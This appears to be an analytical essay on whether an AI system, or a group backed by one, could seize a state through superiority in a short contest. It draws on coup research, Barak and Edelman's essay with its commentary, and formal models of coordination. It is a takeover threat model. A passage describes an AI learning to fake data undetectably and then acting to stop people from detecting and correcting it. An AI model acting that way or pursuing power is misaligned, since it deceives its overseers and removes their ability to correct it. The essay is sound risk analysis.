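# Whether seizing power takes long-range planning or only superiority in a short contest

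## What would it mean for power to be won in a short contest?

Political power can change hands quickly. Coups often end within hours of the first open move, some military campaigns within days, and an intruder can get through a computer network in minutes. Some people who think about the risks of artificial intelligence conclude that an AI system could seize a country without being better than anyone else at planning years ahead, provided it was much faster or more skilful during the contest itself. The same would apply to an AI-backed group, meaning people who use AI systems to take power for themselves. The obvious objection is that the winners of short contests have usually spent a long time getting into position, and that capturing the capital doesn't ensure they will still be governing a year later.

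Evidence that AI systems are poor long-range strategists offers little reassurance if superiority in a short contest is enough to seize power, and much more if it isn't.

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. Control of a state often changes hands in a brief decisive phase.
2. How well each side performs in that phase decides the outcome.
3. AI systems may come to far surpass people at perceiving, deciding and acting over minutes to days.
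4. So an AI system, or a group backed by one, needs no superior long-range planning to take power.

Barak and Edelman are among those who disagree. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they treat taking over the world as a long-term goal and expect AI's advantage to lie in short-term work. Someone who thinks power can be won in a short contest can agree with them about AI's advantage but deny that a takeover requires more than that.

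The conclusion is also modest, because "no superior planning" still allows ordinary planning. An AI that schemes about as well as a capable colonel fits the argument. In an odder version, the AI makes no plans for power and just takes it when an opening appears. Edelman, commenting on LessWrong as benedelman, said he was confused about why one proposed kind of system would fail to plan ahead to disempower humans and yet disempower them when it had the chance. His question seems fair, though human opportunists exist. The argument above doesn't depend on answering it.

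The argument depends mostly on premise 2, where "decides" is ambiguous. It could mean that when two well-placed sides meet, the one that performs better wins, or that the better performer wins however badly placed it was beforehand. The first reading is quite plausible, but the conclusion follows from it only if ordinary planning is enough to become well placed. The conclusion follows directly from the second reading, which is much harder to believe.

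### Three meanings of "horizon"

People use the word "horizon" for at least three different lengths of time: how far ahead somebody predicts, how long somebody prepares, and how long the action itself lasts. These can differ widely, as they do for a town's fire brigade. The town spends years laying water mains, building stations and training crews, but putting out a kitchen fire takes perhaps twenty minutes. Nobody at the station predicted that fire, and the officer in the street can predict only a few minutes ahead, enough to tell which room will catch next.

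A town needs more than a fire crew that is quick during those twenty minutes. Even a faster crew can't save a house on a street without a water main.

A group can prepare to take power without foreseeing how events will unfold. A water main is useful for any fire, whenever it comes. Money, allies, and people in the right offices are similarly useful under a wide range of futures, so a group can gather them for a decade without any good forecast of when or how it will use them. If the world is too unpredictable for anyone to foresee events five years out, that is only limited reassurance, because unpredictability limits long-range preparation less than it limits long-range prediction.

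### Before, during and after

A seizure of power has three parts. *Preparation* is everything the challengers do before the open attempt, including making plans and gaining position, access and allies. The *decisive phase* runs from the first open move until the losing side can no longer realistically reverse the outcome. *Consolidation* is the period afterward, when the new holder of power makes others obey and survives challenges.

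The decisive phase has less clear boundaries than its name suggests. When it ends depends on what the losers could still have done, which observers tend to judge in hindsight. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt deposed President Gorbachev for three days, and someone writing on the second day might well have thought the decisive phase was over.

Scholars also disagree about how much of the preparation for a coup counts as part of it. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, collect definitions of a coup from four centuries. Edward Luttwak, in 1968, defined a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to displace the government from its control of the rest. This definition includes the preparation (infiltration) as well as the decisive phase (displacement), so a coup that displaces the government within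 hours may have begun the previous year. Other scholars include speed in the definition. Patrick McGowan (2003) required that the plotters displace a regime "suddenly", and Christian Bjørnskov and Martin Rode (2019) counted only attempts to take over the executive in less than seven days.

A researcher who uses that last definition will find that every coup was short, because the definition excludes long ones. So premise 1 is partly true by definition, at least for coups. It still has empirical content, because illegal seizures that take under a week do happen and sometimes work. But the fact that coups are quick is weaker evidence about how power changes hands than it sounds.

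### Coups, self-coups and other transfers of power

In this field a *coup* is an illegal, open attempt by people inside the state apparatus to remove the sitting executive. That is close to the definition by Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, who built one of the standard datasets. Each condition shuts something out:

- The attempt has to be illegal. When a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008, that was lawful pressure.
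- It has to come from inside the state. The Tanzanian army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, and Powell and Thyne class that as the work of a foreign power.
- It has to aim at the chief executive. Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over bad food were mutineers.
- It has to be open, which excludes plots and rumours.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democratic institutions, defines a coup by much the same core elements (a perpetrator from the state, the chief executive as target, and illegal tactics). It adds that international law does not definitively define a coup.

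Counting only open attempts leaves out conspiracies that collapse during preparation. Powell and Thyne checked each of 1,259 alleged coups and excluded 167 because they found no overt challenge to the executive. Most of these were plots and rumours, such as the Haitian government's claim in October 2000 that it had foiled a conspiracy and arrested eight senior police officers. The exclusion is sensible, since governments invent plots to justify repression. But a success rate calculated from such data covers only plotters who got far enough to try. It can't be used to tell how many never did, or how much of the outcome was settled before the attempt.

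A *self-coup* is an illegal extension of power by a leader who already holds office. The usual modern example is Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992. This is nearer to the original sense of "coup d'état", which Powell and colleagues trace to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé. In 1639 he used the term for bold, lawless acts by rulers, and writers commonly applied it to acts against rulers only after the French Revolution. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, treats self-coups as rapid moves and compares them with "incumbent takeovers", in which a leader gathers power by small, half-legal steps, though he allows that the two overlap. His database lists 147 verified self-coups between 1950 and 2022.

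Those slow takeovers don't fit premise 1 easily. In the forum that Powell and colleagues edited, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba sort violations by whether they remove an executive or keep one in place, and by how openly they break the constitution. Nicolás Maduro's consolidation in Venezuela, which they date from 2014 to 2021, belongs with the cases that keep a leader in place by changing institutional rules. It is hard to identify a short decisive phase in those seven years. Smith and Borba suggest that moves to keep a leader in power may be more dangerous for democracy than moves to remove one, which would make slow takeovers more than a minor exception.

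*Transfer of power* broadly covers any change in who actually commands a state, whether by coup, invasion, revolt, election or slow accumulation of power. This breadth matters when AI is involved. Officers or ministers who used AI systems to overthrow their own government would be staging a coup in the strict sense, and a president who used them to stay in office illegally would be staging a self-coup. An AI system acting for itself would probably be doing neither, since it is hardly a member of the state elite. The history of coups is an analogy for that case, and applying it requires an argument that it carries over.

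### What "decisive" requires

Occupying a palace or a broadcasting station helps only if other people then obey the occupiers. In 1962 the prime minister of Senegal, Mamadou Dia, tried to take control and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Powell and Thyne use the case to illustrate that civilians in government often start a coup alone, and the armed forces later decide whether it succeeds.

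Diplomats have had to develop a working test of whether power has been won, because they must decide when to treat the new people as the government. In Hansard (1967), the record of the British parliament, the minister George Thomson explained when Britain formally recognised a government that had come in by revolution. The government had to have the obedience of the mass of the population and effective control of much the greater part of the territory, both "with a reasonable prospect of permanence". In Hansard (1979), another minister, Ian Gilmour, gave the same criteria and said successive governments had applied them. The test is useful here because it depends on who obeys whom after the seizure, and for how long, rather than on how impressive the seizure was.

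Researchers who count coups use a much less demanding standard. Powell and Thyne call an attempt successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They admit that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", but they still use it in the current version of their data. They rejected Rosemary O'Kane's stricter rule, which requires the plotters to install a government of their own choosing, because nobody can reliably know what plotters wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for instance, the coup leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

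Seven days is a reasonable threshold for a rule that must be checked against newspapers, but it is a poor guide to whether power has really moved. A junta that falls on the ninth day succeeded by the researchers' rule and would presumably have failed the British one. The longer test is the right one for judging whether an AI could take power, although nine days in power could still be enough to do terrible damage.

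### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

The argument about AI conflates two claims. The *weak thesis* is that power usually passes in a decisive final phase of hours or days. The *strong thesis* is that a side with ordinary preparation and foresight will take power, and keep it, if it is far better than its opponents over minutes to days. Even if the weak thesis were true of every coup in history, the strong thesis could still be false.

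A little arithmetic shows where the gap is. Write the chance of taking and keeping power as

P(position) × P(win, given position) × P(keep, given win).

If short-horizon superiority helps only in the decisive phase, it can raise the chance of winning that phase to 100% at most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 5% chance of reaching a workable position, then a 50% chance of winning, then a 50% chance of keeping power. Its overall chance is 1.25%, which rises to 2.5% if it is certain to win the contest. If the first and last steps are easier, at 80% each, and winning is harder, at 10%, the overall chance is 6.4%, and certainty of winning raises it to 64%. Whether short-horizon superiority is a modest help or nearly all a group needs depends on which example is closer to reality.

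The strong thesis could hold even in the first world, because preparation and consolidation consist partly of short tasks, such as persuading one official or answering one challenge to an order. An AI that was superb at each of these tasks might raise the first and last terms too, without being much of a strategist. How far long projects break down into such short tasks is an open question, and probably the main crux between the two sides.

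The weak thesis would be in doubt if many important transfers of power had no brief decisive phase, as perhaps in Venezuela, or if coups commonly stayed reversible for weeks after the first move. Coup counts that rely on a time limit can't be used to defend it.

More kinds of evidence could count against the strong thesis. Three examples are cases in which the quicker and more skilful side lost because soldiers or officials would not follow it, cases in which a well-informed observer could have predicted the outcome from the two sides' positions before anyone moved, and cases in which quick winners soon lost power. Evidence that the winners prepared would count against the thesis only if they prepared better than an ordinarily competent group could, because the thesis is compatible with ordinary preparation. A run of badly placed challengers who won on speed alone and then stayed in power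 would strongly support it.

All of this requires a measure of how well each side performed during the contest that doesn't depend on who won, which is difficult to get. Historians tend to find that the winners acted boldly and the losers dithered, but it is often unclear whether they would have described the same actions that way if the other side had won.

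## Why might unpredictability confine an AI's advantage to short horizons?

Nobody can predict much about a country's politics ten years ahead, and a cleverer forecaster might not do much better. This is the central idea of a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They expect AI systems to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least some parts of science over the next few decades. But they doubt that the same superiority would make an AI much better than a person at running a company or a country, because so much of what happens over years is unpredictable to anyone.

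### Which goals count as long-term

Barak and Edelman sort goals mainly by how soon somebody can judge the result. A client can judge software when the programmer delivers it, but nobody can judge a national strategy with much confidence until the country has tried it. So winning a game of chess and choosing stocks to maximise next week's return are short-term goals, while planning a company's next decade is a long-term one. Designing a bridge is also short-term, even though the bridge has to stand for a long time, because engineers can test the design before they build it.

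In a footnote, they suggest that long-term planning for a takeover might involve, for example, setting up many companies to earn money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. But their "horizon" measures complexity and the number of people involved as well as time, so a one-day seizure of power is hard to classify. It takes little time, but its outcome may depend on thousands of people, each guessing what the others will do.

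In their view an AI could overpower humanity only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so that anyone who uses only short-term AI is at a severe disadvantage.

They accept for the sake of argument that someone could build a long-term AI, and argue mainly against the second hypothesis. They think an AI could seize power only if that hypothesis were true, because a hostile AI would face people who had short-term AI systems to help them and who might well be able to compete with it.

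Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments under Barak and Edelman's essay. He agreed that AI systems will probably have a comparative advantage in short, well-scoped decisions, and he shared some of their doubts about an AI that outwits humanity through extremely deep schemes. (An AI with a comparative advantage at short tasks could still be better than people at long ones, by a smaller margin.) His main disagreement was about where long-term goals come from. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code, discovers weeks later that the AI faked some usage data, and trains it not to do that again. The AI may learn to stop faking data, or it may learn to fake data only in ways that nobody will ever discover. In the second case, it has a reason to care about what happens long after the task is over.

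Christiano thought that an AI like that, even with only human-level competence at long tasks, would try to use its short-term skills to stop people from detecting and correcting its mistakes. This is speculative, but the argument about short contests requires an AI of this kind, with ordinary ability over months and superhuman ability over hours.

### Diminishing returns to foresight

Barak and Edelman's central claim is that skill at processing information helps less as the horizon gets longer. Their main example is the weather. An elaborate computer model easily beats simple methods at forecasting the day after tomorrow, but for a date next spring, the best anybody can do is roughly the average for the time of year, which anyone can look up. They think forecasts of the whole economy are much the same.

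In their view, forecasting further ahead takes more skill up to a point, beyond which skill stops mattering. Skill helps most in a "sweet spot" in between. They quote similar advice from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and tells forecasters to skip both questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions on which even fancy models do no better than chance. They need only the property that small differences at the start grow into large ones later, and don't claim that politics is chaotic in the full mathematical sense.

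Barak and Edelman apply this argument to an imaginary AI chief executive. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has worked through the possible replies, and there may be no shorter explanation of why the move is good. A business strategy that was equally hard to explain would succeed only if the board followed it blindly for years. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world, where unforeseen events keep happening.

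Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that this misapplies chaos theory. If a system keeps returning to the same limited range of states, as the weather more or less does, its current state eventually carries no information about where it started. Economies and technologies have instead kept growing so far, and she thought this left an AI plenty of room to plan better than people over the long run. Barak answered that one can split the future into a trend, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and a chaotic remainder that amounts to noise over long periods, so a very clever forecaster would gain little from either part. Kosoy replied that slow and fast processes run at the same time and affect each other, so a planner can begin with the slow ones and work back to what to do today.

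Barak's answer seems right for trends that everyone can see. It is much less clear whether politics has slow regularities that only a far better forecaster would find, and we can't learn that from the failures of human forecasters. Another commenter under Barak and Edelman's essay restated their claim as the view that humans are already close to optimal at long-term strategy, so even a brain the size of Jupiter would not be a much better chief executive than a human. That version sounds too strong, though it isn't obvious which step of the argument fails.

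Barak and Edelman give another reason to expect short-range strengths, based on how AI systems are trained. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. If the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence, and every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of learning anything from an attempt falls exponentially with its length. With a 1% risk per step, about 37% of 100-step attempts survive, but only about one 1,000-step attempt in 23,000 does. Christiano agreed that AI systems would be worse at complex skills that people can evaluate only over long periods. But he pointed out that language models learn a lot about how the world changes over long periods, even though developers train them to predict the next word. Engineers may also find ways around the training problem, but the world would still be unpredictable.

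### The Swedish executives

If long-range decisions reward raw cognitive ability less than shorter-range ones do, people who make long-range decisions for a living might not be exceptionally clever. Barak and Edelman look for this pattern in Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, using data from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
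|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 1.2 |

Doctors outscore the heads of large companies, who earned about three times as much. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer executives but fail to hire them, given how much companies pay executives.

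Christiano thought this was the weakest point in the essay, and that the data showed basically nothing about long-term planning. Competent executives are quite clever, even if they aren't at the extreme. Cognitive abilities are only modestly correlated, so the people who are best at one are seldom the best at another. Experience also matters a great deal, and boards don't reliably pick the best candidate. If anything, he took executives' high pay and their tendency to be unusually clever as some evidence that their ability has large effects. The table supports him a little, because the average score rises with company size. Another commenter cited the study *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which used the same Swedish data and found that executives' cognitive ability rose with their companies' assets and their own pay, although the effect wasn't very large.

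A made-up example shows how weak the inference is. Suppose success as an executive depends equally on nine unrelated traits, including intelligence, and boards choose people who are three standard deviations above average on the total. They would average only one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence, not far from the Swedish figure for large companies. But raising one candidate's intelligence by nine standard deviations, with the other traits unchanged, would raise that candidate's total by three. So leaders' modest intelligence scores are compatible with large gains from intelligence far outside the human range, and data on Swedish men can't show whether those gains exist.

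Edelman, writing as benedelman, agreed that the point about executives "might be the weakest in the article". He said that good evidence about how intelligence affects long-term planning in complex systems is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about the thesis. He added that even if cleverer executives perform better, advice from short-term AI might make up for whatever executives lack. He also agreed that the essay's argument should lower some people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe without ruling it out.

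With the executives set aside, the case depends on how errors grow.

### How much further a better forecaster can see

Barak and Edelman call their diagram of skill and horizon a cartoon. A short calculation makes the idea more definite, though it is only an illustration with invented numbers.

Let e0 be the error in what a forecaster knows about the situation at the start, and let λ be the rate at which errors grow. In a chaotic system a small error grows roughly exponentially, so after a time t it is

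e(t) = e0 · exp(λt).

Suppose the forecast becomes useless, meaning no better than a simple baseline, when the error reaches some level E. Setting e(t) equal to E and solving for t gives the *prediction horizon*, which is how far ahead the forecaster can usefully see:

T = (1/λ) · ln(E/e0).

Now take an AI whose starting error is k times smaller. Its horizon is

(1/λ) · ln(kE/e0) = T + ln(k)/λ.

The AI's prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of its precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision extends the horizon by the same amount of time.

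Suppose forecast errors double every hour, and people start with an error one-eighth of the size at which a forecast fails. Their forecasts fail after three doublings, so they can predict three hours ahead. An AI that starts with an error 1,000 times smaller gets about ten more doublings and can predict about 13 hours ahead. If its starting error were a million times smaller than people's, it could predict about 23 hours ahead. To predict a week ahead, it would need a starting error roughly 5 × 10^49 times smaller than theirs, which presumably no system could achieve.

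| Hours ahead | People's error, as a share of E | AI's error, as a share of E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.0125% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.025% |
| 3 | 100% (forecast fails) | 0.1% |
| 8 | forecast fails | 3.2% |
| 13 | forecast fails | about 100% (forecast fails) |

The AI's advantage in foresight is greatest between three and 13 hours, when its forecasts still work and people's don't. After that, both sides are reduced to the baseline. At one hour the AI is far more precise, but people's forecasts are also good enough to act on, so the extra precision may not be worth much. (It could be worth more in a task where every bit of accuracy counts, such as hitting a moving target.)

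In a contest that ends within three hours, the AI's edge would have to come mostly from speed or execution. It might notice a change sooner, decide sooner, or do many things at once with fewer mistakes. The growth of prediction errors doesn't limit any of these, so unpredictability is no reason to expect people to keep up with an AI over minutes.

This calculation limits foresight to a certain number of doublings, however long each one takes. If errors doubled every ten minutes, people could see half an hour ahead and the AI a little over two hours. A crowd, or an army whose officers are waiting to see which side the others join, might well be that unstable. A contest that lasts an afternoon could therefore be too long for even the AI to predict, while a slow one could be fairly predictable.

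It would be difficult to put real numbers into the formula, because it isn't clear what units the error in a political forecast should have, let alone how quickly it grows. The formula also assumes that λ is the same for both sides and that neither can change it. But people in a struggle for power, unlike weather forecasters, change what they are trying to predict. A side can act erratically to make events harder for its opponent to foresee, or settle matters early so that less can go wrong.

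### If the contest fits inside that span

The limit on foresight is reassuring only if taking power requires foresight beyond the AI's horizon. Barak and Edelman assume that it does, given the companies, campaigns and laboratories in their footnote. But if power could change hands in eight hours in the example above, only the AI's foresight would extend to the end of the contest. The argument that an AI has little advantage over a decade also implies that its foresight would help most in a contest this short.

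Two commenters on Barak and Edelman's essay made this objection more simply. One wrote that a superintelligent AI with no advantage in long-term planning would choose simple short-term plans, where it did have an advantage, over complex long-term ones. The other observed that beating an adversary often takes being only one step ahead. For the contest itself, the essay contains no good answer to this, so its reassurance is limited to preparation and consolidation.

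In the comments, Edelman (posting as benedelman) asked a critic, Sam Marks, why an AI without superhuman long-term planning would be more likely to take over than people who want power and have short-term AI to help them. Marks replied that a competent person with such help plausibly could take over, but he preferred to call that a problem of misuse rather than of alignment. The distinction is fair for researchers deciding what to work on, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about an AI-backed group, because if short-horizon superiority is enough, a human can supply the long-term ambition.

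### Steering without a long forecast

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster observes the situation only once, at the start. Almost nobody pursues a long-term goal that way. A cyclist can't predict her bicycle's wobbles ten seconds ahead, but she can ride all afternoon because she notices and corrects each one as it begins.

In the example, suppose people could measure the situation afresh every hour, as precisely as they did at the start, and correct their course each time. Their error would climb from 12.5% to 25% of the failure level each hour, then drop back when they measured again. They could keep going for a year with a prediction horizon of only three hours. A good long-range strategy often works in a similar way. It sets a direction, keeps several options open, and relies on noticing trouble early enough to change course. Forecasts help, but they may not be the most important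 part of such a strategy.

In a reply to Barak and Edelman, Christiano wrote that most planning, including the kind they call three-dimensional chess, is basically short-horizon thinking applied to long-horizon questions. A general, for example, might spend an afternoon thinking about next year's campaign. Christiano also described a view, which he attributed to some dissenters, that almost all long tasks offer plenty of feedback along the way to someone who knows what to look for. But he left open how much of the work of forming new concepts, or of coming to understand a subject deeply, takes a long time. If much of it does, excelling at short tasks won't be enough to excel at long ones.

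Barak came close to the same conclusion while arguing the other side. In his exchange with Kosoy, he suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if no combination of short-term measures of progress could explain it, as with a queen sacrifice in chess. By that definition, much of what a group does to prepare for power isn't purely long-term, since it can count its money, its supporters and the offices it holds every month. Even if Barak and Edelman's doubts about elaborate schemes are entirely correct, a system that is good only at short tasks could still make that sort of preparation.

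Small advantages can also add up to a likely overall win, even when nobody can predict the course of events. Backgammon players can't predict the dice, but the better player usually wins a long match. If one side has a 55% chance of winning each of 100 separate and equally important exchanges, it will win more than half of them about 82% of the time, even though neither side can predict which ones. A struggle for power is seldom this simple, because one early defeat can end it.

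Strategy also involves coordination, which is a separate skill from forecasting. In a paper on AI and international stability, OpenAI lists capabilities that strengthen "planning and coordination in complex strategic competition" among those most important to statecraft. This is a judgement about which capabilities would matter, not evidence that AI systems have them. But an AI that kept a thousand people working on the same plan, and promptly told them when the plan changed, could improve a long campaign without predicting any further ahead than they do.

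Feedback also has limits. The other side gets it too, and some mistakes show up only when it is too late to fix them. A secret group is especially prone to such mistakes because it can't safely ask most of the people whose support it needs. It may not learn whether the army will follow it until it tries to seize power, and if the army refuses, the group probably won't get to correct its course.

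## How quickly are coups decided, and by what?

Plotters usually find out within hours or days whether the army will follow them. The article introducing Powell and Thyne's dataset contains no figures on how long attempts last, which makes it hard to be more exact, but accounts of individual coups give a rough idea. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 were losing supporters by late that afternoon. In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters moved in the evening and were surrendering the next morning. The Soviet attempt of August 1991 lasted three days, and the junior officers who occupied large parts of central Tokyo in February 1936 held out into a fourth day.

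All four of these attempts failed, and failed coups are easier to time than successful ones. A failed coup ends when the plotters surrender or flee, but the moment when a successful one becomes irreversible may go unnoticed.

### Why about half of attempts succeed

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. Outside Europe, where only 12 attempts took place and four succeeded, regional success rates varied little, from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) introduced a newer dataset, Colpus, which starts in 1946 and adds information about who the plotters were and what they wanted. About half of the attempts in Colpus also failed.

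Coup attempts have become much rarer since the mid-1960s, but their success rate hasn't fallen. It rose between 2003 and 2010, when 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. That is weak evidence of a real change, since 18 tosses of a fair coin give at least 12 heads about 12% of the time.

Success here means holding power for seven days. Powell and Thyne added a coup attempt in Niger to their data on the day it began, 29 August 2026, and said they would code its outcome within a week. Naunihal Singh, whose *Seizing Power* (2014) is the main study of why coups succeed or fail, also uses a week, but requires the new government to be "substantively different" from the old one (quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains a separate list of coups, requires a month of effective authority.

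A one-week rule makes anything that helps plotters get through the first week look important in these data, without showing the effect of anything that helps them govern for a year.

We may not learn much from the success rate, even about the decisive phase. The rate has stayed near one half for decades in very different countries, which looks like chance. Capozza's working paper *When Coups Win* (2026) offers another explanation, that plotters choose when to move.

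A simplified version of the idea goes like this. Suppose winning is worth G to the plotters and losing costs them L. With a chance p of success, the gamble is worth taking once pG is at least (1 − p)L, which happens when p reaches

L / (G + L).

If plotters watch their chances rise gradually and move as soon as the prize justifies the risk, every attempt will have the chance of success at which they chose to move. The success rate then measures how plotters weigh the prize against the risk of hanging, and we can learn little from it about the governments they attack. If the prize and the penalty matter equally to them, half of all attempts will succeed.

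A stable success rate is not evidence that skill makes no difference. If an AI system improved every group's chances, groups that wait for even odds before attempting a coup would reach them sooner, and some would reach them that otherwise never would. There would be more coups, but about half would still succeed.

The theory assumes that plotters judge their chances well, which seems optimistic because they can't ask most of the army what it would do. Some plotters also have to move early because the police are about to arrest them. But choice of timing must explain at least part of the pattern, since few people would risk their lives on an attempt they expected to fail.

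### Battles, elections and coordination games

Scholars have compared coups to battles, elections and coordination games. The comparison to battles is most closely associated with Edward Luttwak, whose definition of a coup included infiltration. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), Luttwak stressed secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill, and assumed that the more competent side would probably win. If coups are more like elections, the winner is the side that more soldiers and politicians prefer. A historian of Nazi Germany described the attempted coup of 20 July 1944 to Orbach as a last election in which only the generals voted, almost all of them for Hitler.

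Singh rejects both comparisons and argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each participant's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. An officer who dislikes the plotters may still join them because he thinks everyone else will, and he doesn't want to be on the losing side or start a civil war.

| If coups are like | What decides them | What a much faster and more skilful side would gain |
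|---|---|---|
| Battles | Strength and tactics | A lot, because competence wins |
| Elections | Which side people prefer | Little, unless it could change people's loyalties within hours |
| Coordination games | Which side people expect others to join | A lot, if it could make people expect it to win |

Singh supports his view with a game-theoretic argument, statistics on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, and detailed case studies. The game is the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Officers on opposite sides of a coup similarly prefer different winners, but would mostly rather accept the other side's than shoot at each other.

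Singh's best evidence is probably his case studies. He spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They said they had looked after themselves and their soldiers by joining the side more likely to win. This also helps explain why coups tend to involve few casualties and why plotters are keen to capture radio stations. In Singh's view, a good broadcast convinces officers that the coup has already succeeded and that nearly everyone supports it, rather than arguing that the cause is just. He calls this "making a fact", because the claim may become true once officers believe it.

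Officers' memories of their own motives aren't entirely reliable, and a man who backed the losing side has good reason to say his choice wasn't political. But public opinion seems to be a poor guide to coups. A woman who reviewed Singh's book for Good Authority, a political science website for the public, had once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most people there strongly rejected military rule. After Singh replied, she conceded that her reasoning had been completely wrong.

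The statistics are harder to interpret. Singh finds that attempts by senior officers succeed most often, followed by those of middle-ranking officers and then those from the bottom ranks. He argues that a general can more credibly claim that the army is behind him. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, also find that coups from the top of the military are much more likely to succeed than those from lower down. Singh finds too that the results of a country's past coups are related to the results of later ones, as one would expect if officers use history to guess who will win.

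Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, objects that the statistical case depends only on these two correlations, and that both have other explanations. For example, generals command more troops. Capozza's argument suggests another. If generals have more to lose than lieutenants, they may wait for better odds before acting, and so succeed more often even if rank doesn't help once the coup has begun.

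Capozza also says that success rates are highest for the plotters with the least firepower, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that generals win because they have more weapons. In his model, a plotter's strength comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra numbers do not increase it. He also expects undecided officers to choose a side early, because the winners will purge the losers. A reputation for brutality can therefore help plotters, but only up to a point, since few people want to join a junta that might purge them next.

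Singh's data are also limited because he counts only attempts that involve some part of the military, police or security forces. Powell and Thyne warn that military-only definitions tend to pick out successful attempts because they leave out failures like Mamadou Dia's in Senegal. A definition like Singh's could also miss such failures, which would be some of the best evidence on how expectations form.

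### How a change in expectations can bring down a government

A small mathematical model makes the coordination account more precise. It is a *global game*, a coordination game in which each participant has slightly noisy private information. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) develops a version that researchers can fit to coup data. The model below is simpler but works the same way.

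In a model of a coup, many officers decide at the same moment whether to join. An officer who joins loses c whatever happens and gains 1 if the coup succeeds. An officer who stays out gets nothing. The coup succeeds if the share of officers who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. If θ is 0.5, the plotters need at least half the officers.

Suppose everyone knows θ exactly, and it is between 0 and 1. If all the officers expect the others to join, each gains 1 − c by joining, so they all do. If they all expect the others to stay out, anyone who joined would lose c, so nobody does. Both outcomes are stable, and the model does not determine which will happen.

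Now suppose each officer has a private estimate of θ that is very slightly wrong. Officers with low estimates think the regime is weak and join, while those with high estimates stay out. An officer whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff between the two groups is indifferent between joining and staying out.

This officer knows that everyone with a lower estimate than hers will join. But she can't see the error in her own estimate, so she doesn't know whether it is higher or lower than most. She might have the lowest estimate in the army, in which case almost nobody will join, or the highest, in which case almost everybody will. To her, the share who will join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

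This step gives the result. Let θ* be the strongest regime that a coup can overthrow. Since the errors are tiny, an officer at the cutoff knows that the regime's strength is very close to θ*. If every share is equally likely, the chance that at least θ* of the officers will join is 1 − θ*. (The chance that a random number between 0 and 1 is at least 0.4, for example, is 0.6.) Joining has to be worth exactly what it costs her, so

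1 − θ* = c, and therefore θ* = 1 − c.

In Baker and colleagues' version, a participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and the threshold is b/(1 + b). In the version above, a participant gains 1 − c or loses c, which corresponds to b = (1 − c)/c, so their formula also gives a threshold of 1 − c.

If c is 0.6, a coup succeeds only against regimes with a strength below 0.4. If c falls to 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.7.

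| Regime's strength, θ | Outcome if joining costs 0.6 | Outcome if joining costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Falls | Falls |
| 0.5 | Survives | Falls |
| 0.6 | Survives | Falls |
| 0.8 | Survives | Survives |

The regimes in the two middle rows fall although nobody has gained or lost a soldier. The cost might have dropped because officers stopped believing that the government would execute them if the coup failed. Each officer is then a little more willing to join and knows that the others are too, so the total effect is much larger than the effect on any one officer alone.

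In this model, being very skilled at persuasion is less of an advantage than it first appears. With tiny private errors, the outcome depends only on θ and c, so even a brilliant broadcast would have no effect if it changed neither. Baker and colleagues point out that this unique outcome requires officers' private information to be precise enough, compared with what they all know in common about the regime's strength. Otherwise the model again has several stable outcomes. A broadcast that everyone hears, and that everyone knows the others have heard, adds to the common information. If it is convincing enough, the outcome could again depend on expectations alone.

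The model is also only a rough guide to real coups. It predicts that either everyone joins or nobody does, but real coups often fail after some people have joined. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that give global games only limited support. Simpler theories, in which people reason just a few steps ahead, often fit the participants' choices better. The model also gives no advantage to acting quickly, because everyone decides at once, whereas real officers can wait an hour to see what the others do.

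### Moscow, August 1991

At about six in the morning on Monday 19 August, Soviet radio and television announced that President Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee had taken over. Tanks entered Moscow that morning. The committee, which included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, had cut Gorbachev off at his holiday house in Crimea the evening before.

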